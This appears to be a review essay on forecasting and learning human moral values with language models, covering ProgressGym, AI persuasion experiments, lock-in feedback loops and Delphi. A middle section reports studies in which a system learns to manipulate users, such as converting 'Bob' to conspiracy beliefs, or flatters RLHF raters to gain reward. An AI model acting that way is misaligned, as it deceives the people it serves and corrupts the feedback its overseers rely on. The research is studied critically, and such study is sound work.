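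Downey's analysis of the GSS showed that attitudes to premarital sex became much more liberal. The pill probably contributed, but the GSS can't establish this because it began twelve years after the pill's approval and has no measurement from before the change. Women's education and employment were also growing in the same decades, and religious authority was weakening. Inglehart's theory offers another explanation, since people who feel secure should care less about rules that tie sex to having children.

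Other sexual norms help to separate these explanations. The pill also made pregnancy less likely in an extramarital affair, yet disapproval of affairs has barely changed, presumably because most people object to the betrayal, which the pill does not prevent. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose enormously, although pregnancy had never been the objection. Removing a harm therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for a norm to weaken.

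A forecaster in 1955 who had heard the pill described would have needed to tell these cases apart. Asking people why they objected might have helped, but only if they gave their real reasons. Someone who opposed premarital sex on religious grounds might still have warned a teenage daughter about pregnancy because that argument was more persuasive. A model trained on advice columns and parenting manuals would then have overestimated how much the norm depended on the risk of pregnancy.

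Vintage models would allow a version of this test. The training text of talkie, for example, ends 30 years before the pill was approved. A researcher could describe the pill to it in neutral words and ask separately about premarital sex, affairs and homosexuality. But a good result could be luck, since there would be only a handful of norms to score. Researchers would need to repeat the test with other inventions, including some that people expected to transform morals but that had little effect.

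### Simulated societies

Asking a model for a single number leaves out the feedback between people that helped spread mask wearing. Some researchers therefore build simulated societies. They give each of thousands of copies of a language model a description of a different person, let these agents read news and exchange messages over many rounds, and record how their answers change. To explore a new condition, they run the simulation with and without it and compare the results.

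*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a large system of this kind. One run of 15 rounds with 19,235 agents required about 275,000 calls to a language model, even after the researchers had grouped similar agents to reduce computation. They checked different simulations against past opinion trends, census data, official statistics and market data. Some of these comparisons went well, but they all concern things that happened. The researchers acknowledge that a "what if" experiment, which they consider the most valuable use, is hard to check because the alternative never occurred. The difference between their two runs therefore shows what follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measured effect.

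A simulation can match a past trend for the wrong reasons. If the agents' training data includes evidence that acceptance of same-sex marriage grew, they may become more accepting whatever happens in the simulated news. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) raise a related doubt about whether agents based on language models carry out the behaviour that researchers intend. In older simulations, a programmer could write a rule that an agent joins a riot once five others have joined, and anyone could check the code. Researchers who instead instruct a language model to "be easily influenced by your neighbours" cannot be sure that it will behave that way.

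*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how prices on two prediction markets move after a news event, without modeling individual agents. People on these markets bet on questions such as who will win an election, so the price is roughly the traders' estimate of the probability. The system uses recent prices and one piece of news to predict the next day's price. If no news seems relevant, it predicts no change, as the naive baseline does.

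Training was difficult because nobody had recorded which event moved which price. Yu and colleagues gave another language model the day's news and the price change that followed, and had it judge which event best explained the change. They then trained their system to make the prediction without seeing the outcome. The system predicted the direction of change 4% better than baselines such as GPT-5.5 on one market, Kalshi. Its results on the other market, Polymarket, were competitive.

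Because new prices arrive every day, researchers can check this method thousands of times, which is impossible with norms. But the prices measure what traders expect to happen, and a trader can bet on a court ruling while thinking it immoral. The causal interpretation also assumes that the news was not caused by what people already believed. Yu and colleagues say that when this assumption fails, the system only predicts and doesn't identify causes. It would often fail with norms, since a government may legalise something because the public has started to accept it.

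Larger models may not solve these problems quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) compared 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power. As the models grew, simulations of opinions and behaviour mostly improved rapidly, especially for groups that appear often in English web text. Forecasts over time improved more slowly. All 85 models were far smaller than typical commercial models, so this slower improvement may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

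## What happens when AI systems are trained on forecast values?

Researchers have mostly forecast norms to test how accurate the forecasts are. Qiu and colleagues proposed progress alignment, which would train AI systems on where people's values seem to be heading. They also built ProgressGym, a collection of historical text, models and tests for comparing ways of doing this. Their first results give little reason to think that training on extrapolated values works better than regularly retraining on current ones. Even with better extrapolation, a system that millions of people consult may change the values it is supposed to forecast.

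### Models that stand in for nine centuries

ProgressGym contains 38 GB of books, letters, legal documents and other text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. It records some large changes. For example, a measure of attention to religion that Qiu and colleagues built from the text peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and fell steeply after the seventeenth.

People from earlier centuries can't be interviewed, so the researchers trained models to answer in their place. They started with two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained copies of each further on text from a single century. This produced 18 models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The researchers then trained the models to respond to questions, using about 3,000 question-and-answer examples that GPT-4 had selected as apparently free of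 value judgements and references to any particular period.

The researchers measured a model's values with 5,104 questions. One is whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. Another describes a student who missed a graded assignment and could invent a family tragedy to get a second chance. The answers give a score on each of 19 dimensions, such as avoiding deception, loyalty to one's group and a traditional view of the world. The 19 scores form a vector, like a word embedding, so the cosine between two models' vectors measures how similar their values are.

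### Following, predicting and influencing

In each of ProgressGym's three tasks, an AI system moves through history one century at a time. It can't observe people's values directly, so it has to learn them from the answers of each century's stand-in.

The first task is to follow the values of the current stand-in. The score is the cosine similarity between the system's values and the stand-in's after each round of training, summed over all rounds.

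The second task, prediction, also rewards the system for resembling later centuries. Let *c*(*n*, *k*) be the cosine between the system's values after round *n* and the values of the stand-in for century *k*. The score is

Σₙ Σₘ max { *c*(*n*, *k*) : *k* ≥ *m* }.

For each starting century *m*, this measure takes the system's closest match among that century and all later ones. It then adds up these matches over every starting century and every round, so a close match with a late century counts many times.

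Suppose there were only three centuries, and a system's cosines with them were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its highest cosine would be 0.9 from the first century onwards, 0.8 from the second and 0.7 from the third, for a total of 2.4. If the order were reversed, the highest would be 0.9 from every starting point, for a total of 2.7. The score measures how close a system is to later values, not whether those values were better, though Qiu and colleagues call it a measure of progress. They give 45 as the full score, which doesn't obviously follow from the formula, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how close any of them came to a perfect score.

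In the third task, co-evolution, the AI system also influences a simulated human. The human learns partly from the next century's stand-in, which represents the ordinary course of history, and partly from the AI system's answers. The score measures how close the simulated human comes to the values of later centuries. A system that repeats old values should slow the human's movement toward those later values.

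### Extending preferences into the future

The simplest algorithm, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong alignment, retrains the system every century on the preferences of the current stand-in. It does not forecast change, so it serves as the naive baseline.

The extrapolative algorithm forecasts preferences and then trains a model on the forecast. For each question, every stand-in chooses between the same two answers, and the algorithm records the choice as a label of +1 or −1. It then fits a curve through the recent labels and extends the curve.

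The researchers tested two versions, labelled 1,1 and 2,2. The first number is how many centuries ahead the algorithm forecasts, and the second, *M*, is the order of the curve. The paper defines this order inconsistently. Its printed rule sets the *M*-th difference between successive labels to zero, which would produce a polynomial of degree *M* − 1. Version 1,1 would then just repeat the latest label, as lifelong alignment does. But a theorem in Appendix H fits a polynomial of degree *M* to the last *M* + 1 centuries, and a footnote treats lifelong alignment as version 0,0. Both make sense only if *M* is the degree, so version 1,1 is almost certainly a straight line extended by one century, and version 2,2 a quadratic curve extended by two.

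The quadratic version's forecast is 6 times the latest label, minus 8 times the previous one, plus 3 times the one before that. Suppose the question is whether a servant should obey an unjust master, with −1 for "yes" and +1 for "no". The table shows what each method would do with four possible histories that end in "no".

| Labels in three successive centuries | Following | Straight line, one century ahead | Quadratic, two centuries ahead |
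|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +17 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |

The label's sign is the forecast answer, and its size determines how many copies of the example go into the training data, up to a maximum of five. For instance, a label of +3 adds three copies.

With labels like these, the straight line never forecasts a change of answer and can only put more weight on the current one. The quadratic curve forecasts a change only in the last row, where people switched from "yes" to "no" and then kept to "no" for another century. The curve turns where the answers level off, so it forecasts a strong return to "yes". Neither version can forecast that people will adopt an answer they haven't given in the centuries it uses, as a method for anticipating the abolition of slavery would have needed to do.

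Recording the share of people who give each answer, instead of a single choice, would help. If 20% gave an answer in one century and 40% in the next, a straight-line forecast would put it at 60%, a new majority, in the century after that.

### Did training on forecasts help?

The researchers combined each algorithm with two kinds of training. One was RLHF. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly towards the preferred answers without first training a second model to score them. In each century, the system either continued from its previous state or started again from the original model. All the runs used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. These were the scores on the prediction task:

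| Algorithm | Starting point | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Previous state | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Following | Original model | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight line | Previous state | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Straight line | Original model | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Quadratic | Previous state | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Quadratic | Original model | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the best extrapolating version scored 29.5 on prediction, well above the 23.3 for following, which trains on current values. With DPO, following scored 31.7, the highest prediction score overall, compared with 31.3 for the straight-line version and 30.1 for the quadratic version.

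The advantage of extrapolation under RLHF probably has little to do with foresight. Repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it stopped giving usable answers, and each such round counted as zero. Even on the task that tests following, which gives no reward for looking ahead, the quadratic version scored 6.8 and the following method 4.3 when both used RLHF. Qiu and colleagues attribute the quadratic version's lead to its greater stability.

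The DPO results raise doubts about whether the task measures foresight. If it did, some method should have scored well on following and badly on prediction, or the reverse. Instead, every method's prediction score was between 4.50 and 4.57 times its following score. The most likely explanation is that the stand-ins for different centuries are so similar on this measure that a system close to one is close to all of them.

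Extrapolation did best on the co-evolution task, where the quadratic version with DPO scored 38.96. By comparison, following scored 36.65 with DPO and 38.65 with RLHF. Extrapolation with RLHF broke the models before they could finish. The results table gives no margins of error, so a lead of 0.3 over the best following method is weak evidence that extrapolation is better.

Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and use them to suggest hypotheses for later work. One is that DPO suits progress alignment better than RLHF, which it beat in 13 of 15 direct comparisons. This pattern is much clearer than any difference between following and forecasting.

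### How much history do the stand-ins contain?

Even a decisive result would have rested on very few observations. Nine centuries allow only five checks of a quadratic forecast two centuries ahead. The first runs from the fifteenth century to the seventeenth, and the last from the nineteenth to the twenty-first. The data for these checks overlap, and they all come from a single course of history. One-century steps are also very coarse, since American support for legalising marijuana rose from 12% to 70% in 54 years.

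The stand-ins are also less historical than their names suggest. Llama 3 had already learned from a huge amount of modern text, so each stand-in began with information about what happened after its period, which is the leakage problem again. When the researchers asked the larger thirteenth-century model about God and the king, its answer was that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject.

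Preparing the text may have modernised it further. The researchers had another language model, Mistral-7B, correct scanning errors and translate old English into modern English. One of their sample documents is dated 1269 but is a modern English edition of a work about Saint Francis. Translation can alter moral vocabulary, which matters most here.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On questions about the foundations of morality, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. Another possible explanation is that the models, which were all built on Llama 3, mostly kept its modern values. Vintage models would help to separate these explanations, but too little text survives from the thirteenth century to train a large one for that period.

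A deeper limit is that the algorithm only extends answers to a fixed list of questions. Extending seventeenth-century views on honour and obedience would not produce the concept of data privacy. The researchers call the emergence of new concepts a foundational challenge. They suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy as well as extending trends.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

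In a talk about ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues listed two-way influence between human and machine values as a key challenge. The co-evolution task covers only part of it. In the printed procedure, the AI system learns only from the original stand-ins, not from the simulated human it has influenced, so its influence never affects its training data. By contrast, the developers of a real system would collect new preferences from people who had been using it for years.

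Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for a prediction that affects its own outcome. Suppose that 50% of a country would support some policy next year if no AI system existed. A popular assistant, trained on a forecast of 70%, treats the policy as widely accepted, and public opinion moves some fraction *w* of the way towards the forecast. Support will then be

(1 − *w*) × 50 + *w* × 70.

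If *w* is 0.2, support reaches 54% and the forecast misses by 16 points. If *w* is 0.9, support reaches 68% and the forecast misses by only two points, although in both cases it is equally wrong about what people would have thought without the assistant. So the more influence a system has, the less we can infer about its foresight from its accuracy.

Retraining on the new figures corrects the error slowly when influence is strong. If *w* stays at 0.9 and developers set each year's forecast to the previous year's result, support is still 57% after ten years. If *w* is 1, any forecast comes true, so retraining never corrects the error.

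A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Opponents of the policy may campaign harder when they hear it is about to win, and people who dislike the assistant may move away from whatever it seems to favour. In both cases the forecaster needs to know how people respond to the forecast as well as what they think now.

### How far can a conversation move opinion?

The size of *w* depends partly on how persuasive language models are. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports the largest experiments on this. In three studies, 76,977 British adults rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers had told the models to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

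Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved towards the model's side by these amounts:

| Model | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them must come mainly from later training. On average, a tenfold increase in training computing power added about 1.6 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about three points more.

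Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, or roughly three to four points. But if a third of the population had one such conversation, the national average opinion would differ by only about one point a month later. A change like those the GSS has recorded over decades would take many conversations, all pushing the same way. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or level off, or whether the repetition provokes resistance.

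An ordinary assistant is not told to persuade, so it probably has less influence in a typical conversation. However, the most persuasive of the eight strategies in the experiments was to supply facts and evidence, which assistants often do already. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. An assistant could therefore influence people while giving everyone much the same arguments, and the effects would not cancel out across a population as those of rival campaigners might. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

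People persuade one another too, so a fair test compares AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 5.6 points more than people who had made it through a four-round persuasion tournament.

### Whose values count when values can change?

A system can learn to persuade people without being told to if its training rewards it for changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed how in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a family of reward functions, *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

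In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Once he has been turned into a believer, he rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores highest by converting Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand.

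The researchers compared eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The values they end up with | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | The values they start with | Can lock those values in |
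| Natural shifts | The values they would have had without the system | Can't improve on that course, and may still push people away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their values at each moment, without altering how those values develop | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Their values now, with no planning ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
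| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values they could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Planning fewer steps ahead does not reliably solve this problem. It removes the reward for slowly converting Bob, but a system that ignores the future has a strong incentive to offer clickbait, which attracts people today but loses their trust later.

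The natural-shifts objective comes closest to progress alignment. At each step, it weights every possible reward function by the chance that the person would have held it without the system. If, without the system, Bob would have had a 70% chance of holding values that rate an action at +10 and a 30% chance of holding values that rate it at −20, the action scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. Qiu and colleagues similarly describe their extrapolation as predicting what human values would have been without the AI system's intervention.

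This approach can go wrong even with a perfect forecast. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition without ever pursuing it. A system that serves the values he would have had without its influence will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

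To find out what people would have thought without AI, researchers need people whom AI hasn't influenced, and these become rarer as more people use it. Researchers can project pre-chatbot opinion trends forward for a few years, but the GSS results show how quickly such projections can fail. After those few years, nobody can tell whether a gap between a forecast and a survey comes from the AI system, something else in the world or a bad forecast.

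Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage without a complete theory to help friends whose wishes change.

### Are chatbots and their users reinforcing each other?

If developers train a model on its users' opinions and users then trust the model, the same opinions can keep passing between them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could cause lock-in, where a whole population confidently holds a false belief and the alternatives fade.

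The mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user regularly gets a new, slightly unreliable measurement. The system gives each user's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. Users treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice.

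Each time beliefs travel from the users to the system and back, the weight of this recycled evidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is about 0.25, so the recycled evidence fades and everyone eventually settles on the true value. With both weights at 0.2, the product is about 4. The recycled evidence grows too fast for new measurements to outweigh it, and the early errors become permanent. The researchers prove that when the product is above 1, the group is certain never to settle on the true value.

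Qiu and colleagues point out that people probably give less weight to a large group than to a few friends, so trust may fall as the number of users rises, and even millions of users may not bring the product above 1. The model also leaves out conversations between users and assumes that nobody notices the double counting. It is an awkward fit for norms because it assumes that the unknown quantity has a true value on which good evidence would converge, and people disagree about whether moral questions have one.

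The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies started with differing views taken from a debating forum on Reddit. In every round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the copies had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows that a loop can cause convergence under favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

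The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

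They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other causes would act gradually. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. When they followed individual heavy users instead, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (*p* = .07).

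The diversity of subjects people ask about is also a poor measure of the diversity of their opinions. If everyone began asking about the same election, subject diversity would fall even if they disagreed about it more fiercely. A new version of a model may also attract different questions because it is better at some tasks than others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity dropped after the updates, and suggest that the rise among GPT-3.5 Turbo users may reflect people discovering more things to do with a chatbot. Research is also divided on the older worry that recommendation algorithms create echo chambers, and reviews have reached no firm conclusion.

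Randomised trials would give much better evidence. The researchers suggest that companies could run them on their own chatbots, or that outside teams could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. These trials would also help forecasters, because the comparison group would show how opinions develop with less influence from the system. They would still understate the effect on a whole society if people in the comparison group talk to friends who use the chatbot every day.

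## Should AI systems learn values from human language?

Opinions uninfluenced by AI are becoming harder to collect, but people wrote an enormous amount before chatbots existed, and language models already learn from this text. Some researchers want AI systems to take their values from it, as well as learn what people value. Others think text is an unreliable record of human values, or that a system could learn everything in it and still behave badly.

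### The case for learning from text

Nobody has managed to write down human values as a list of rules. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why with the example of choosing a product. A shopper might care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, effect on the environment and any number of other criteria. Even with only 24 criteria, someone would have to score the product on each one and weigh 276 pairs of criteria against each other. The right weights also depend on the product, so those for a child's car seat would be wrong for a vase. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they use, so their list would omit many of them. King Midas, for example, left out his wishes to eat and to hug his family when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

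Text contains much of this missing detail. The Midas story shows that food and family matter more than gold, and complaints, reviews and letters to advice columns show many smaller priorities. Writers also give reasons, argue with each other and imagine situations that have never occurred, whereas a list of rules contains only verdicts. For example, a rule against opening other people's letters doesn't mention email, but a newspaper column that explains why reading a stolen letter wrongs its owner gives a reason that also applies to email.

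In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that an AI system able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Riedl says in Vice's *AI Can Learn Values From Reading* that human culture has no user manual, but that its stories contain many examples of good and bad behaviour. Harrison points out in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that teaching values by demonstration would take a great many demonstrations, while stories are plentiful.

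Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, built on an earlier program called Scheherazade. According to the news site Innovation Toronto, Scheherazade used crowdsourced stories to work out a plot graph of the normal course of events. Quixote turned the graph into rewards for an AI agent that was learning by trial and error. If the agent has to bring home a loaf of bread as fast as possible, running out of the shop with it is quickest, but people in the stories queue and pay first. Suppose the agent earns 5 points for queuing and 5 for paying, and loses 1 point per minute. If the two steps take four minutes, it gains 10 points and loses 4, so paying becomes the better strategy. Riedl and Harrison called their work preliminary.

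Language models learn from far more text, and nobody has to sort it into plots first. Heylighen argues that they absorb values from this text along with facts. The tests of everyday manners support this, at least for average American norms.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) goes further and argues that developers will soon have a usable description of human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, had long argued that it would be hard to specify human values precisely enough for a machine. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from a burning building, and a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of it, because the wish didn't specify that she should survive unharmed. Barnett argues that GPT-4,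 then OpenAI's leading model, generally does what people intend and, when asked whether an outcome is good, gives an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that models hold a lot of information about what people value. For that information to guide a system's conduct, the text must also be a fair record of people's values, and the system must act on what it has learned.

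### What text leaves out

Most people publish little, and those who publish a lot are not typical, which is probably one reason models know some countries better than others. But every other source of values also depends on particular people, and the raters who give human feedback are a far smaller group than the writers whose text a model learns from. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that if most raters overlook antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they discuss is to choose raters from the people the harm affects most. Developers could do something similar with text by asking a model what a particular group would object to, but they could trust the answer only where surveys or members of the group confirmed it.

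Writers also tend to report what is unusual. Newspapers cover the passenger who punches a bus driver and ignore the thousands who say thank you. A system that treated frequent mention as a sign of approval would badly overestimate how acceptable murder is. Language models mostly avoid this error because people who write about murder usually make clear that it is terrible.

Models have more difficulty learning about behaviour so ordinary that nobody comments on it. This might explain why GPT-4.5 misjudged how appropriate it is to wave to a friend in one's own room, an error that newer models largely avoided.

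Gaps in the written record are harder to overcome when a norm is about to form or change, because people rarely defend a rule until someone breaks it. Before phones had cameras, hardly anyone had reason to write about whether a guest may film a dinner party. Published complaints about gossip and eavesdropping already gave some of the relevant reasons, but a model would have had to recognise that they applied to filming.

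People also write one thing and do another. Someone who praises honesty in a blog post may lie on a tax return, yet still sincerely disapprove of lying. This inconsistency therefore matters less than it seems if the aim is to learn norms, and few people would want an AI system to learn honesty from dishonest behavior.

The more serious problem is that people may misstate what they approve of, as in preference falsification, or answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. In their example, most users say yes, but the same users might well say no if asked whether it was fair to the authors.

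### Can conduct settle what people want?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that people's values can't be inferred from what they do, rather than what they say, without further assumptions. This is true even for an observer who can perfectly predict everything a person will do.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner *p* turns those values into choices, including any mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is the complete list of what the person does in every situation:

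π = *p*(*R*).

The observer sees only π, and many combinations of *p* and *R* produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

Suppose a man always smokes when he is alone and never smokes near his children. In the table, not smoking is always worth 0, so a positive number means he wants to smoke.

| Explanation | Value of smoking alone | Value of smoking near the children | How he chooses |
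|---|---|---|---|
| He wants exactly what he does | +1 | −1 | Takes the better option |
| He wants the opposite of what he does | −1 | +1 | Takes the worse option |
| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |
| He wants to quit | −1 | −1 | Takes the better option, unless he is alone and a craving wins |

All four explanations predict his behaviour perfectly, so watching him for longer would not show which is right. But a system that accepted the first would buy him cigarettes, one that accepted the second would encourage him to smoke near his children, and one that accepted the last would help him quit.

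When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann found that this doesn't solve the problem. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No explanation can be much simpler than π, because one short instruction (apply *p* to *R*) turns any explanation into π. The first three explanations are hardly more complex than π, since each consists of the list of the man's actions plus a few words, such as "and he wants the opposite". They are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. Reversing both the values and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into an absurd one of about the same length.

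Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the others, since it has to describe cravings and other human weaknesses in detail. They also assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, take little space. But even if the reasonable explanation were as simple as the others, we couldn't use simplicity to pick it out.

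### Does language supply the missing assumptions?

People's interpretations of each other often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have derived from observation alone.

Text is full of such assumptions. Doctors, novelists and relatives of smokers write about people who want to quit and can't, but hardly anyone writes about a person who wants the opposite of everything he does. If the man says he has tried to stop three times, a language model will probably favour the last explanation in the table, as most people would.

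Text also contains people's reasoning, which can distinguish motives that lead to the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Anyone who knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob could tell which motive she had. A written account of her thoughts would help, if it was honest and she understood her own motives.

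Because of that condition, the proof also applies to language. Speaking and writing are kinds of behaviour, so they are part of a person's policy. When the smoker says he wants to quit, he may mean it, or he may only want his wife to stop complaining. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about his honesty. A developer who relies on a language model is in effect assuming that people usually interpret each other correctly. This assumption is sensible, and far better than the absurd explanations in the table, but the developer has chosen it and it can be wrong.

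Learning values from language is least reliable across cultures and periods. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also change with norms. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A model trained on their earlier writing might have treated a gay man's wish for a partner as a symptom, and concluded that helping him meant changing his desires. It would have needed to anticipate changes both in how people explained his desires and in whether they approved of them.

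### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI tried to teach moral judgement through language with Delphi, a system it put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training Unicorn, a language model specialised in common-sense questions, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Users could describe a situation in their own words, and Delphi replied with a short verdict.

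Small changes in a description often produced sensible changes in Delphi's verdict. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, but as justifiable during a meeting.

Delphi judged 92.8% of examples correctly when tested on cases it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But the comparison favoured Delphi, because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data, and "correct" meant agreeing with the crowdworkers. General-purpose models have since done well on tests of manners, so a special collection of judgements may no longer be necessary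 for ordinary cases.

The public quickly found failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon required users to accept conditions before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged biases and inconsistencies, including trouble with illegal acts. They wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

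Visitors to Delphi's site were often looking for failures, so the examples they shared can't be used to estimate how common failures were. But the site eventually received over four million queries. Even if Delphi had been as accurate on those as on the test, it would have given about 288,000 wrong answers.

Better accuracy would not have answered the main objection to Delphi. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues argue that even a representative collection of moral judgements would make Delphi useful only for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right. They also argue that a system that issues verdicts inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers intend. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a descriptive model, but the critics point out that Jiang's team also listed "judge" as the last of four stages for a machine ethics system.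 Some of Delphi's verdicts amounted to medical advice.

The form of Delphi's answers supports this objection. "It's wrong" sounds like a ruling. An answer like "about 80% of the people we asked would object" would report people's opinions, making the disagreement visible and letting readers wonder why the other 20% would not object. It would still influence people, because majorities are persuasive.

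Combining many people's judgements can also produce contradictions that none of those people would accept. Suppose three people answer three questions:

| | Does smoke harm children? | Is it always wrong to harm children? | Is it wrong to smoke near children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each person's answers are consistent, so a model that learned the most common answer to each question would learn the contradiction.

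Jiang and colleagues related Delphi to the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics requires people sometimes to change a theory to fit their moral judgements, and sometimes to reject a popular judgement because it conflicts with justice. Delphi did only the first, by learning patterns in people's judgements. It could not learn from the Norm Bank which popular judgements deserved rejection, and those judgements matter most if norms are to improve.

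Jiang, Hwang and colleagues returned to the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They note that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions. This reliance is a good reason to study how well such systems judge moral questions, since people will ask them anyway. But it also strengthens the critics' case, because people who consult a system before deciding are using its predictions as advice.

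### Knowing a norm and acting on it

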